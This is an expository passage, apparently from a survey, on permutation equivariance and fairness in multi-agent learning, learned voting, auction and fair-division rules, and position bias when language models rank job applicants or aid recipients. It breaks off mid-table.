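Under the first reward, each task needs its own specialist. If both members split their effort equally, neither member puts more than half a unit into either task. Under the second reward, two half-efforts are as good as one full effort. Under the third, having both members work on the same task is enough.

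In a simulated game of tag, two chasers pursued two runners and earned points only if they caught both. Chasers with separate networks scored 3.47 more than chasers with a shared network, who tended to go after the same runner. With eight chasers and three runners, separate networks scored 1.24 more. When catching any runner was enough, the shared network scored 0.30 more in the small game and 3.71 more in the large one, though the last figure varied widely between training runs.

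Team members that share a network can behave differently from one another if they can see each other. Amir and colleagues showed this in a task where agents had to cover several goals. When two agents saw only the goals, the shared network sent both to the midpoint between the goals, and separate networks scored 0.21 more. The researchers then gave the agents a sensor for nearby teammates. As they increased its range, the advantage of separate networks shrank and eventually disappeared, because agents with a shared network could choose different goals. This supports the view that the pursuers did not need fixed identities to divide the work, although the goal-covering task was different and probably easier.

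### Fair-ER and its penalty

Grupen and colleagues also propose a version with adjustable strength, Fair-ER. Each pursuer keeps its own network, but training adds a penalty for every pair of teammates i and j:

1 − cos(πᵢ(s) − πⱼ(s)).

The penalty is 0 if two pursuers choose the same direction, 1 if their directions are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. Because the actions are directions, the formula uses a cosine, which treats 359° and 1° as only two degrees apart. The program averages the penalty over states and teammates and multiplies it by a weight λ.

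| Weight λ | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Ordinary training, with one usual capturer |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | Success holds up until speed falls to 0.7, with small losses of fairness |
| 0.9 | Fair, but success is similar to Fair-E's or worse |
| 1.0 | Success is worse than Fair-E's |

At speeds of 0.8 and above, fairness reduced success little or not at all. Below 0.8, success fell quickly under the larger weights. The researchers conclude that skilled teams can be fair with little loss of success, and that the loss grows as teams become less skilled. They had to tune λ by hand.

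However, the penalty does not measure equivariance. In one example, the evader is in the middle of a triangle with a pursuer at each corner. If all three pursuers run towards the middle, the plan is perfectly equivariant, but their directions differ by 120° and every pair gets a penalty of 1.5. The penalty would be zero if they all ran north, even though the evader could then escape.

A penalty of zero does not guarantee fairness either. In the earlier example, every pursuer moves in the direction from pursuer 1 to the evader, so their directions always match and there is no penalty. But only pursuer 1 is heading for the evader, so it would probably make most of the captures.

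The formula makes more sense if s is a single pursuer's view of the game, which the program feeds to both networks. The penalty would then measure how much the networks differ. But the paper describes it as a penalty on actions that differ from those of teammates. On that reading, it discourages surrounding the evader, which slow pursuers need to do, and pushes the team towards the uniform behaviour that Thakur and Singhal found under order penalties. The poor results at high λ may therefore be due more to pursuers acting alike than to fairness.

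### Drawing and rotating roles

A team can also keep its roles and change who fills them. Suppose the ordinary team has networks for one capturer and two herders, and a program randomly assigns the three networks to the pursuers before each game. The team is exactly as successful as before, because the pursuers are identical and their starting positions are exchangeable. Each pursuer now has a one-third chance of being the capturer, so knowing its number no longer helps to predict its reward. I(R; Z) is therefore 0, which makes the team exactly fair.

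Fairness in this sense therefore allows members to act differently. But the pursuers need a common random signal, because separate draws could produce several capturers or none. Wang and Lawry exclude common signals from their model and note that allowing them would enlarge the set of possible joint policies. Allowing them could also change which members count as interchangeable.

The role must also last long enough to be useful. The program can store it as a temporary column in each pursuer's row, so that the same pursuer remains the capturer for the whole game. A policy that takes this column as input can be equivariant even though the team's members have different jobs.

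Taking turns gives more even results than a lottery, as it does with places in a programme. Over 99 games, a rota makes each pursuer the capturer exactly 33 times, while a lottery does so 33 times on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7.

The conflict returns if members differ in skill. Suppose the team succeeds in 90% of games when its best pursuer is the capturer and in 60% when either of the others is. Choosing the capturer by an equal lottery would then give only 70% success. An equivariant policy could always give the role to the best pursuer if its input included a column for skill, but the captures would then be unequal. Practice can create such differences in skill, because someone who always has the same job gets better at it. Developers can avoid this problem in software by copying one pursuer's network to another, which is impossible with people.

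Grupen and colleagues did not test a lottery or a rota, and the later dissertation *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* repeats their results without adding such a test. The closest later evidence concerns teams that change roles during a task. In *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Büchi, Flageat and colleagues (2026) designed a task in which one member must stand on a pressure plate to keep a door open. Once the others are through, one of them must hold down a second plate so that the first member can follow.

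The policy has a shared network and a second network that adjusts it for each member. The adjustments depend on what the members observe and on the latest event, such as a door opening, and stay fixed until the next event. Of the methods the researchers tested, only this one completed the task. When it could assign behaviour only once, at the start, the last member got stuck behind the door. The complete method also worked when the researchers removed a member partway through. The experiment shows that learned teams can reassign jobs, but the researchers did not measure whether members got equal shares of them. They also had to define the relevant events in advance.

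Evidence from teams that include people is more tentative. *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (2025) reports that some teams seemed to be just as efficient when a robot followed a fairer algorithm that took people's preferences into account.

### Roles without fixed identities

*MAWAM* separates a robot's role from its identity. In one of its simulated tasks, two robot arms hold a camera and a third holds up a piece of meat. With role labels, the team succeeded in all 100 trials. When the researchers gave all three arms the same label, it succeeded in only 8. The arms still lifted the camera in 74 trials, but usually none of them lifted the meat. Giving one label to both camera holders and another to the third arm brought the success rate back to 100%.

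In a task where one robot arm holds a lid and another places food, the team succeeded in 78% of trials when its identity codes were randomly reassigned during training, 43% with fixed codes, and 22% with a learned label for each input slot. Each arm needed a way to determine its role, but tying identities to input slots made the team worse at this task. In a photography task with four arms, the three kinds of code worked about equally well.

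Role labels limit which members are interchangeable. If two arms are labelled "holder" and one "presenter", exchanging the holders leaves the labels unchanged, but exchanging a holder with the presenter does not. *Any-Subgroup Equivariant Networks via Symmetry Breaking* (2026) generalizes this by starting with a network that is equivariant to every permutation and adding an input that only some permutations leave unchanged. With that input held fixed, the network is equivariant to those permutations. In a human team, fairness would then depend on whoever assigns the labels.

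Some methods learn the roles too. *R3DM* (2025) infers each member's role from its past observations, while all members share the same weights. *CORD* (2025) uses a controller that assigns roles from information about the whole team. If the rule for choosing roles treats members symmetrically, neither approach requires a permanent capturer. By contrast, *Prism* (Kim, Oh and Kim, 2026) gives each member its own learned adjustment to a shared network, because fully shared networks often make members behave alike. The adjustments create variety but tie it to particular members.

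Fixed identities can also make it harder to work with strangers. Suppose one team learns that its lowest-numbered member attacks, and another learns that its highest-numbered member does. If members of the two teams work together, they may all attack or all wait. Other-play, a training method that *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) builds on, discourages such conventions. In every training game it relabels the world separately for each agent, using only relabellings that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. Agents can then rely only on cues that the relabelling doesn't change.

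### When the symmetry is only approximate

Real team members are rarely identical, and their surroundings may favour some of them. The work on vehicle-to-infrastructure systems considers road networks that are only roughly symmetric. It proves an upper bound on how much performance an exactly equivariant policy can lose. The bound depends on how far the rewards and the probabilities of the next state depart from symmetry, and it is zero when both are exactly symmetric.

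Other designs relax equivariance where the symmetry fails. *Symmetries-enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a non-equivariant network after an equivariant one. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (2025) trains two models to predict what happens next, one with the symmetry and one without. Where their predictions differ most, a learned gate switches from the equivariant policy to an unconstrained one.

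In a policy for people, such a gate could let row numbers influence decisions again whenever it opens. A designer who knows why the symmetry fails can avoid this by adding the reason as a column, such as a member's speed or a broken motor, and keeping the whole policy equivariant.

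## Learned rules for voting, auctions and sharing

In the tables so far, only the order of the people was arbitrary, because each column held a particular attribute, such as age or need. In an election or an auction, the columns are candidates or items for sale, and each cell contains one person's value for one option. The order of the columns is then also arbitrary.

A rule with one output per cell should therefore satisfy

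f(PXQ) = P f(X) Q

for every permutation P of the people and every permutation Q of the options. Both reorderings apply to the whole table. Moving a candidate's column for all voters only relabels the candidates, but swapping two entries in a single voter's row changes how that person voted.

### A layer with four weights

In *Deep Models of Interactions Across Sets* (2018), Hartford, Graham and colleagues worked out which linear layers have this property. They wanted to predict film ratings from a table of users and films.

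A linear layer links every input cell to every output cell, so a table of 100 voters and 5 candidates needs 500 × 500 = 250,000 weights. As in the two-weight layer for a single column of numbers, links of the same kind must have equal weights. Here there are four kinds, because a link can connect a cell to itself, to another cell in its row, to another cell in its column, or to a cell in a different row and column. That leaves four weights for a table of any size:

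yᵢⱼ = w₁xᵢⱼ + w₂rᵢ + w₃cⱼ + w₄m,

where rᵢ is the mean of row i, cⱼ is the mean of column j and m is the mean of the whole table. The layer may also add a constant and apply the same nonlinear function to every cell. Hartford and colleagues proved that no other form is possible.

Suppose A and B each need one of two interview slots, K and L, and value them as follows.

| | K | L | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|
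| A | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Column mean | 8 | 4 | 6 |

With weights of 1, −1, −1 and 1, the output for A and K is 12 − 9 − 8 + 6 = 1. The other outputs are −1 for A and L, −1 for B and K, and 1 for B and L. The positive outputs mark the better assignment, even though A values both slots more than B does and both people prefer K. Giving K to A and L to B produces a total value of 18, compared with 17 the other way round. If L is listed before K, the two columns of outputs swap and the assignment stays the same.

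When some cells are empty, for example because a voter scored only some candidates, the layer can average over the filled cells and remain equivariant.

### Elections

An election has one result for everybody, so the final step of a voting network must combine the rows. If the output is a list of winning probabilities, one per candidate, the condition becomes

f(PXQ) = f(X) Q.

Reordering the voters has no effect, a property called anonymity. Reordering the candidates reorders their probabilities in the same way, which social choice theorists call neutrality.

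A rule that must name one winner cannot always satisfy both anonymity (treating voters alike) and neutrality (treating candidates alike). If one of two voters prefers K to L and the other prefers L to K, the candidates are interchangeable, and only an even lottery treats them alike.

In *Learning to Elect*, Anil and Bao (2021) tested Deep Sets, the Set Transformer and a graph network, all of which guarantee anonymity. They trained these and an ordinary network of similar size on simulated elections with up to 99 voters and 29 candidates. One task was to copy established voting rules. In *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs*, Li, Shah and Giusti (2026) repeated this task with a network that guarantees both anonymity and neutrality. The table shows how often each network picked the same winner as the rule.

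| Rule | Who wins | Best anonymous network, 2021 | Ordinary network, 2021 | Anonymous and neutral network, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The candidate with the most first places | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Borda | The candidate with the most points, where higher ranks earn more | 99% | 95% | 100% |
| Copeland | The candidate who wins the most head-to-head contests | 83% | 81% | 78% |
| Maximin | The candidate who does best in their worst head-to-head contest | 80% | 75% | 70% |
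| Kemeny | The top candidate in the ranking that agrees best with voters' pairwise preferences | 94% | 76% | not tested |
| Single transferable vote | The last survivor as the weakest candidates drop out | not tested | not tested | 49% |

The 2026 test was harder because its elections had 100 voters and 20 candidates, while the training elections had at most 50 voters and 10 candidates. The 2021 results come from elections of the sizes used in training. For Kemeny, these had at most 10 candidates because the exact winner takes so long to compute.

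The anonymous networks of 2021 also worked with more voters than they had trained on. With 150 to 199 voters, they matched the Borda winner 95% to 99% of the time. The ordinary network could not process these elections because its input had room for only 99 voters.

Anil and Bao then trained the networks to find the candidate with the highest total value to the voters, given only the voters' rankings. In one set of simulations, the best anonymous network found this candidate 69% of the time and the ordinary network 67%, compared with 56% for Borda and 42% for plurality. Learning therefore improved the results much more than symmetry did. The main advantages of the anonymous networks were their guarantee of anonymity and their ability to handle any number of voters.

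These networks still had a fixed place for each candidate, so they could favour whoever was listed first on the ballot. Li and colleagues removed these places by representing an election as a graph. Each voter and candidate is a point, and each voter is linked to every candidate, with the link carrying the voter's score for that candidate. The points are labelled only "voter" or "candidate". In each layer, every point combines its own data with a summary of what it receives over its links, using the same formulas throughout. After four layers, the network discards the voters' outputs and turns the candidates' outputs into probabilities.

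They also trained Deep Sets for comparison. With 75 voters and 10 candidates, its best version matched the Borda winner in 46% of elections. Their own network was always right, even with 15 candidates. They attribute the difference to neutrality. But Deep Sets had reached 96% in the 2021 study, where it had about ten times as many weights, so network size or training probably explains part of the gap.

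A network that learns to copy the best choice receives the same penalty for every wrong winner. Suppose three candidates have total values of 100, 99 and 20. Choosing the second costs voters almost nothing, but counts as just as bad a mistake as choosing the third. Li and colleagues instead trained their network to maximise

p₁W₁ + p₂W₂ + … + pₘWₘ,

where pⱼ is candidate j's probability of winning and Wⱼ is the welfare that candidate would bring. When voters gave only rankings, this raised welfare on all three measures they tried, which were the sum, the product and the minimum of the voters' values. The network that copied the best choice often identified the single best candidate more reliably, but its mistakes were worse.

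### Voters who misreport their preferences

Anonymity and neutrality do not protect an election from tactical voting. Suppose a rule elects the candidate whose lowest score from any voter is highest, and three voters have these honest scores:

| | K | L |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Voter 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Voter 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

L wins because its lowest score is 0.6 and K's is 0.5. If voter 1 instead gives L a score of 0, K wins. Voter 1 gains 0.3, but the total value to all three voters falls from 2.1 to 1.9. The rule treats every voter and candidate alike in both cases.

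Gibbard's theorem shows that any deterministic voting rule with at least three possible winners either lets one voter dictate the result or sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting their preferences. A designer can still try to limit the harm that misreporting causes.

Li and colleagues trained a second network to vote strategically by changing the scores of about 20% of voters, each time to raise that voter's own expected value. Meanwhile, the voting network learned to keep welfare high despite the false scores. The researchers then froze the voting network and trained new strategic voters against it, which is a stricter test because the new training could find weaknesses that the earlier training had missed.

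The result depended on what the strategic voters knew. When they knew only their own preferences, the frozen network consistently produced higher welfare than one trained on honest votes. When they knew everyone's preferences, the frozen network was resilient in six of nine combinations of data and welfare measure. When they knew who would win if everyone voted honestly, they could still exploit it. Continuing to retrain the network kept welfare high in that case too, but would mean changing the rules after each election.

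### Auctions

An auction network receives a table of bids, with one row per bidder and one column per item. It returns gᵢⱼ, the probability that bidder i gets item j, and pᵢ, the amount that bidder i pays. Relabelling bidders and items should relabel the allocation in both directions, but payments belong only to bidders:

g(PBQ) = P g(B) Q and p(PBQ) = P p(B).

The seller usually wants the highest expected revenue from an auction in which nobody gains by bidding dishonestly. Economists solved this problem for a single item decades ago, but the two-item case is not fully understood even with one bidder. Researchers therefore train networks to find good auctions by maximising revenue and penalising regret, which is the most a bidder could gain by submitting a false bid.

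In *A Permutation-Equivariant Neural Network Architecture For Auction Design*, Rahme, Jelassi and colleagues (2020) compared a symmetric network with RegretNet, an earlier auction network without built-in symmetry. They draw on a theorem that some optimal auction is equivariant if the bidders' values come from the same distribution and the items are interchangeable before the values are drawn. The proof averages an optimal auction over all relabellings, much as Tu and colleagues did with policies. Every relabelled auction has the same expected revenue, so the average does too. Bidders can't gain by lying in any of the relabelled auctions, so they can't gain by lying in the average.

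RegretNet came close to the optimal revenue but did not find a symmetric auction. With four bidders and five items, any table of bids has 4! × 5! = 2,880 possible orders. After training on 500,000 examples, the difference between the highest and lowest revenue across orders of the same bids was mostly between 3.8% and 15% of the estimated optimum.

If bidders agreed to register in whichever order made their total payment lowest, the seller would lose more than 8% of expected revenue with six bidders and ten items. The loss grew with the number of bidders.

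The symmetric network uses the four-weight layers in three parts. One part estimates the probability that each item is sold, another estimates who gets it if it is sold, and the third sets the fraction of their expected value that each bidder pays. For example, if an item is sold with probability 0.8 and would then go to bidder A with probability 0.75, A gets it with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. If A bids 10 for this item and the payment fraction is 0.5, A pays 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 = 3. The fraction never exceeds 1, so honest bidders do not expect to lose money.

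With one bidder and two items, the symmetric network earned 0.551, slightly more than the optimal revenue of 0.550. This was possible because its regret was small but not zero. When Rahme and colleagues trained the symmetric network and RegretNet on just 20 examples with two bidders and two items, only the symmetric network worked well on new bids. After training on five items, it also worked with anywhere from two to ten items, but not with different numbers of bidders.

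### When bidders differ

Symmetry can reduce revenue if the seller knows that some bidders tend to value the items more. Suppose a firm sells software licences to a business and a student, who each value a licence at either 4 or 10. The business has an 80% chance of valuing it at 10, and the student has a 20% chance. Charging the business 10 and the student 4 earns 8 + 4 = 12 on average.

An equivariant auction that receives only the bids cannot tie a price to a particular bidder, but it can use one bid as a clue to who made the other. The best rule of this kind sets a bidder's price at 10 if the other bids 4, and at 4 if the other bids 10. It earns an average of 7.2 from the business and 3.6 from the student, or 10.8 in total. Nobody gains by lying, because a bidder's price does not depend on their own bid.

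If each row also states whether the bidder is a business or a student, an equivariant auction can set separate prices and earn the full 12. The mistake was therefore to treat the two bidders as interchangeable when the table left out relevant information that the seller had. Whether a seller should use that information is a separate question, especially if the category is age or nationality.

The revenue lost by using a symmetric network can be small in practice. Rahme and colleagues tested two bidders and two items whose values came from different distributions. When the parameters of these distributions differed by a factor of 100, the symmetric network earned 0.37 and RegretNet earned 0.39. When they differed by a factor of ten, the symmetric network did as well as RegretNet or slightly better. They note that in some real auctions only bidders or items within the same group are interchangeable,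 and their network cannot represent this partial symmetry.

*Advancing Differentiable Economics* (2025) handles such cases by adding positional encodings for the bidders. This works only if each position in the input always holds the same bidder or the same kind of bidder.

The paper also covers auctions in which people bid on bundles, where the columns are not fully interchangeable either. Three items form seven bundles, whose columns can be ordered in 7! = 5,040 ways, but the items can be relabeled in only 3! = 6 ways. Swapping items K and L swaps the bundles {K} and {L} but leaves {K, L} where it is. A network that ignored the order of the bundles could not use the fact that {K, L} contains {K} and {L}, so the design can add positional encodings for bundles as well.

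Other recent work keeps the symmetry but changes the network. *Neural Double Auction Mechanism* (2024) learns auctions with several buyers and several sellers, and makes the result equivariant by transforming the inputs that ordinary layers receive. According to the survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), auctions learned by networks that use self-attention between bidders and items often raise more revenue than older designs, and the networks adapt better to different numbers of bidders and items. These networks are also harder to train, and designers must take more care to enforce the auction's constraints.

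### Dividing goods without payment

Heirs who divide an estate, or food banks that share donations, cannot use prices to decide who gets what. *FAIRFORMER* (Mascioli, Goyal and Chakraborty, 2026) trains a network for such problems. Its input is a table of how much each person values each item, and a person's value for several items is the sum of their values for each one.

The network has two encoders. One produces a list of numbers for each person and the other a list for each item, and self-attention within each encoder lets people be compared with people and items with items. The items then attend to the people, so that each item's list reflects who wants it. After more self-attention among the items, the network gives every pair of item j and person i the score

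sⱼᵢ = zⱼ · hᵢ + αvⱼᵢ,

where zⱼ and hᵢ are the final lists, vⱼᵢ is the person's value for the item and α is a learned number. The second term favours people who value the item highly, and the first lets the network correct for what everyone else receives. A softmax over the people turns each item's scores into shares. There are no positional encodings, so the shares are equivariant in both directions.

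Training maximises Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the values that people receive. Nash welfare is zero if anyone gets nothing of value, so maximising it favours allocations that give everyone something. After training, each item goes to the person with the largest share of it.

The resulting allocation may still cause too much envy. Some envy is inevitable when there is only one valuable item, so Mascioli and colleagues require envy-freeness up to one item. One person may envy another only if removing some single item from the other person's bundle would end the envy. A repair program looks for pairs that violate this condition and moves an item from the envied person to the envious one, choosing the item that raises Nash welfare most. In the experiments, three passes through all pairs were always enough.

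The table compares this method's welfare, as a percentage of the best possible, with that of three existing approaches on 10,000 random problems with 10 to 60 people and at most 60 items. In round-robin, people take turns choosing their favourite remaining item. Envy-cycle elimination gives each item to someone whom nobody envies. If there is no such person, it first passes bundles around a circle of people who each envy the next. The third method gives every item to whoever values it most and then applies the same repair program.

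| Method | Nash welfare, average | Nash welfare, lowest for any problem size | Total value, average | Milliseconds for 20 people and 60 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFormer with repair | 96.7% | 93.0% | 95.9% | 2.2 to 2.8 |
| Highest value with repair | 93.9% | 89.3% | 93.6% | 0.002 before repair |
| Round-robin | 93.7% | 87.2% | 92.3% | 0.6 |
| Envy-cycle elimination | 79.3% | 39.2% | 79.0% | 14.8 |

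The FairFormer percentages are for a version trained on many problem sizes. A version trained only on 10 people and 20 items did almost as well, with an average Nash welfare of 96.6%. The advantage was larger when a few items were much more valuable than the rest. For 10 people and 20 items, a network trained on such values reached 98.3%, compared with 87.9% for the highest-value method and 87.6% for round-robin. All the competitors were hand-designed, so these results show the benefit of a learned rule but do not isolate the effect of symmetry.

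The order in which people are listed can also affect the outcome after the network has produced its shares. Mascioli and colleagues break all ties by position in the list. Suppose A and B are identical, A is listed first, and there are three identical items. The network gives A and B equal shares of everything, so the tie-break gives all three items to A. The repair program moves one item to B and then stops, because B would no longer envy A if one of A's two remaining items were removed. A gets two items and B gets one, and listing B first would reverse the result.

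The repair program checks the pairs in list order, and an early transfer can change which later transfers are necessary, so the outcome can depend on that order even without ties. Round-robin has a similar fault if the same person always chooses first. Shuffling the people before either procedure would make it equivariant in distribution.

### Sharing a common fund

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained a network to share money among people and then let those people vote on the result. In each round of their game, four players received coins and chose how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a sharing rule divided it among the players. One player, the "head", received 10 coins per round. The other three also received 10 each in some games, and in the rest they each received the same smaller amount.

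The researchers compared the network with three fixed rules. The strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally, and the libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times their own contribution. The liberal egalitarian rule pays each player in proportion to the fraction of their own coins they contributed. In the following example, the fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

| Coins received | Coins contributed | Strict egalitarian | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian |
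|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 4.4 | 0 | 0 |

All three rules are equivariant, so requiring equivariance does not help choose between them. An equivariant rule may also pay the head differently, because each player's row includes the number of coins they received.

Koster and colleagues state that their network, described in the preprint *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), is equivariant to the order of the participants. Each player's input row contains the coins received, the coins contributed and the ratio between the two. For every ordered pair of players, a shared function computes a message from their rows. A shared function then combines the sum of each player's incoming messages with that player's own data. After a second round of messages, each player has one score, and a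 softmax turns the four scores into shares of the fund.

The network also has no memory of earlier rounds. The researchers point out that this, together with equivariance, prevents it from tracking an individual's past contributions, which they consider good for privacy. Equivariance alone would not prevent tracking, because a policy could follow a player through a history stored in that player's row. The network can still recognise the head player in an unequal game from the number of coins.

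Training with real people would have taken too long, so the researchers first trained other networks to imitate how people had played and voted in earlier games. They then trained the sharing network to win as many simulated votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule, the strongest of the fixed rules in simulation. Finally, new human players played under the learned rule and a rival rule, in varying order, and voted for the one they wanted to play under again.

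| Rival | Votes for the learned rule | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 513 of 776 | 66% |
| Libertarian | 450 of 740 | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 951 of 1,744 | 55% |
| Network trained with self-interested simulated players | 421 of 736 | 57% |

The learned rule also won 62% of the votes against human referees, who had practised for about an hour and earned money for each vote. But when the head received 10 coins and the others 2, it got only 47% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, a difference that could be due to chance.

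The learned rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, but paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. This encouraged contributions without taking so much from the head that they stopped contributing. In unequal games, the network trained with self-interested simulated players paid mainly the three poorer players, so the head soon stopped contributing and everyone lost. The researchers did not test an order-sensitive version of their network, so the votes are evidence that people liked the learned rule, but not that its symmetry was the reason.

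Counting every vote equally treats the four players symmetrically, but it lets three of them outvote the fourth. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority at a minority's expense, and suggest adding protections for minorities to the training objective.

*Deep mechanism design*, a later review (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), describes a way to train a sharing rule without fixed rules to compete against. The method starts from a random rule, lets people vote between two games played under it, trains a new rule on simulated copies of those people, and repeats. After about seven rounds, the learned rule was more popular than strong rules designed by people. But participants who know that their behaviour will shape the final rule could act strategically during data collection to influence it. Treating all participants alike does not prevent this, since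 each has the same opportunity. The review reports that researchers in the field do not consider such rules ready for real use, especially for redistributing wealth or setting public health policy.

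## Language models that compare candidates

An employer can paste several résumés into a language model's prompt and ask which applicant to interview. The model acts as a population policy in which each résumé is a row, but nothing guarantees that it is equivariant. Most language models have positional encodings and a causal mask, so a résumé's place in the prompt affects how the model processes it.

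Early tests found large order effects. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) presented candidates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in six different orders, and the probability of choosing a particular candidate varied markedly with the order. GPT-4 often chose with near certainty, although the researchers had tried to write prompts that would make the probability one half.

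Prompts often number the candidates, so an apparent order effect could instead be a preference for the number 1. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) separated the two by giving larger numbers to earlier options. Most models chose mainly from the front of long lists, including lists of 160 options, and the paper attributes this mainly to the order rather than the numbers.

### Stronger and weaker résumés

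In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested whether the order of candidates can outweigh their qualifications. They used 14 jobs in India from information technology, law, healthcare operations, medicine and education. For each job, they generated a basic résumé with only the required qualifications. They then made seven weaker versions by removing one, two or three of these, and seven stronger versions by adding one, two or three preferred qualifications. This produced 15 résumés per job and 210 in total. Human experts compared some pairs of résumés, and about 80% of their 186 judgments agreed with the intended ranking.

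The researchers gave four open-weight models pairs of résumés, each pair in both orders, and asked them to choose the stronger candidate or declare a tie. All four models chose the stronger résumé significantly more often when it came second. The difference was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though the paper does not specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases. It shows the effects for MiniMax-M3 and GPT-OSS-120B only in a graph.

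When the stronger résumé came first, Nemotron and DeepSeek chose it less than half the time. Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker résumé was more likely to win in this order. But the models could also declare a tie, so some of the other comparisons may have been ties.

The models also received lists of four résumés in all 24 orders. The strongest résumé was still the most likely to win, but its chances were highest when it was listed last and fell as it moved towards the top.

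The evidence that names affected the models was weaker. The researchers added Indian surnames to the résumés and compared surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which have constitutional protection, with other surnames. They found no significant overall effect on scores or shortlisting in any model. Some individual scores differed sharply. For example, GPT-OSS-120B gave one weakened résumé 55 points out of 100 under the name "Pooja Nadar" and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy". But the researchers picked out such cases afterwards, and the differences went in both directions.

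A separate test used 400 first names associated with different ethnic groups in the United States. Only Nemotron showed significant differences between groups, 29 in total. For the same surgeon's résumé, for example, its median score was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. All four models showed an order effect, but its size is not directly comparable with that of the name effect, because the models scored one résumé at a time in the name tests and compared several in the order tests.

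### An audit of hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, measured order effects and demographic effects on the same scale. They sent five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, 40,726 requests about job applications, credit files and emergency patients. The names on the applications suggested different races and genders. In the ranking task, a model ranked four people by priority, with ties allowed. They fixed their main test and 36 demographic comparisons before collecting the data.

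None of the 36 comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. But the person listed first ranked 0.11 places higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.18), equivalent to moving up one place in about one list in nine.

The order effect was 0.094 standard deviations, and the largest demographic effect in the ranking task was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference could be due to chance, so the audit does not establish that order matters more than race or gender. The order effect was also a single planned check, reported without correction for multiple tests.

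The models always gave all four applications the same rank when they differed only in the name, or only in a hobby or neighbourhood, but never when they differed in quality. An auditor therefore has to shuffle candidates who differ in quality to detect this effect.

This audit found an advantage for the first person, while Roy and colleagues found one for the last. The two studies shared no models and used different tasks. An employer therefore cannot assume that a particular position is favourable, and cannot correct for order by subtracting a standard bonus.

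### Ranking people for housing and aid

*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi et al., 2025) used real records of homeless households in St. Louis. Two small models, one from the Llama family and one from DeepSeek, compared two households' answers to a questionnaire and chose which household should have priority for housing. A program combined the choices for about 40% of all pairs into a full ranking. The researchers produced two rankings with each model and measured the correlation between them, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

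| Group | Households | Llama, first run against second | DeepSeek, first run against second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 325 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 698 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 561 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

A household's priority thus depended heavily on which run the agency used. The rankings also correlated only weakly with the official vulnerability scores (between −0.20 and 0.22). The two runs sampled different pairs, which explains some of the disagreement, and the study did not measure how much was due to order. The models were small because the confidential records could not leave the researchers' own computers.

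In a later study, *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) randomized the order of each pair. This prevents a household from gaining by its place in the original file, but order effects can still make the comparisons contradict each other. Suppose a model compares applicants A, B and C, with need scores of 7.0, 7.2 and 6.9, and adds 0.25 to whoever comes second. B beats C in either order, but A beats B if A comes second, and C beats A if C comes second. There is a one in four chance that both happen, in which case A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

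The researchers counted such circles in comparisons of homeless households and emergency patients. In a large group, at most about a quarter of all sets of three can be circular, and deciding each comparison by coin toss would produce about the same proportion. Of three small models, Llama had the fewest circles on all four datasets. Qwen had the most on three of them, yet its final rankings were the most consistent between runs on all four. A model's comparisons can therefore contradict each other within a run and still produce a similar ranking in the next run.

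The study did not separate order effects from other causes of circles. It argues that circles are unfair to individuals whatever their cause, because a person's rank depends on how the program happens to resolve the contradictions.

### Guarantees and costs

Several methods reduce or remove order effects. The table assumes that each résumé is 1,000 tokens long, where a token is a word or part of a word. It leaves out the instructions and job description, which every call repeats.

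| Method | Guarantee | 4 candidates | 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each person in a separate call | Equivariant | 4 calls, 4,000 tokens | 10 calls, 10,000 tokens |
| Compare every pair in both orders | Equivariant | 12 calls, 24,000 tokens | 90 calls, 180,000 tokens |
| Average over 8 random orders | Equivariant in distribution | 8 calls, 32,000 tokens | 8 calls, 80,000 tokens |
| Average over all orders | Equivariant | 24 calls, 96,000 tokens | 3,628,800 calls, 36.3 billion tokens |
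| Process the candidates as a set | Equivariant | 1 call, 4,000 tokens | 1 call, 10,000 tokens |

At one call per second, averaging over all orders takes 24 seconds for four candidates and 42 days for ten. The guarantees assume that the model always gives the same output for the same prompt. If its answers vary randomly, even the exact methods are equivariant only in distribution. The program that turns the results into decisions must also not break ties by list position.

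Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) compared remedies most directly, in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*. They trained a small language model to choose from a list of options and applied eight remedies to it. The model answered multiple-choice questions, classified requests and navigated websites, so the options were not people. The order gap in the next table is the model's average accuracy minus the share of questions it got right in every order tested.

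| Method | Average accuracy | Order gap |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 67.9% | 10.4 points |
| Correct for the model's usual preference for each position | 67.9% | 12.5 points |
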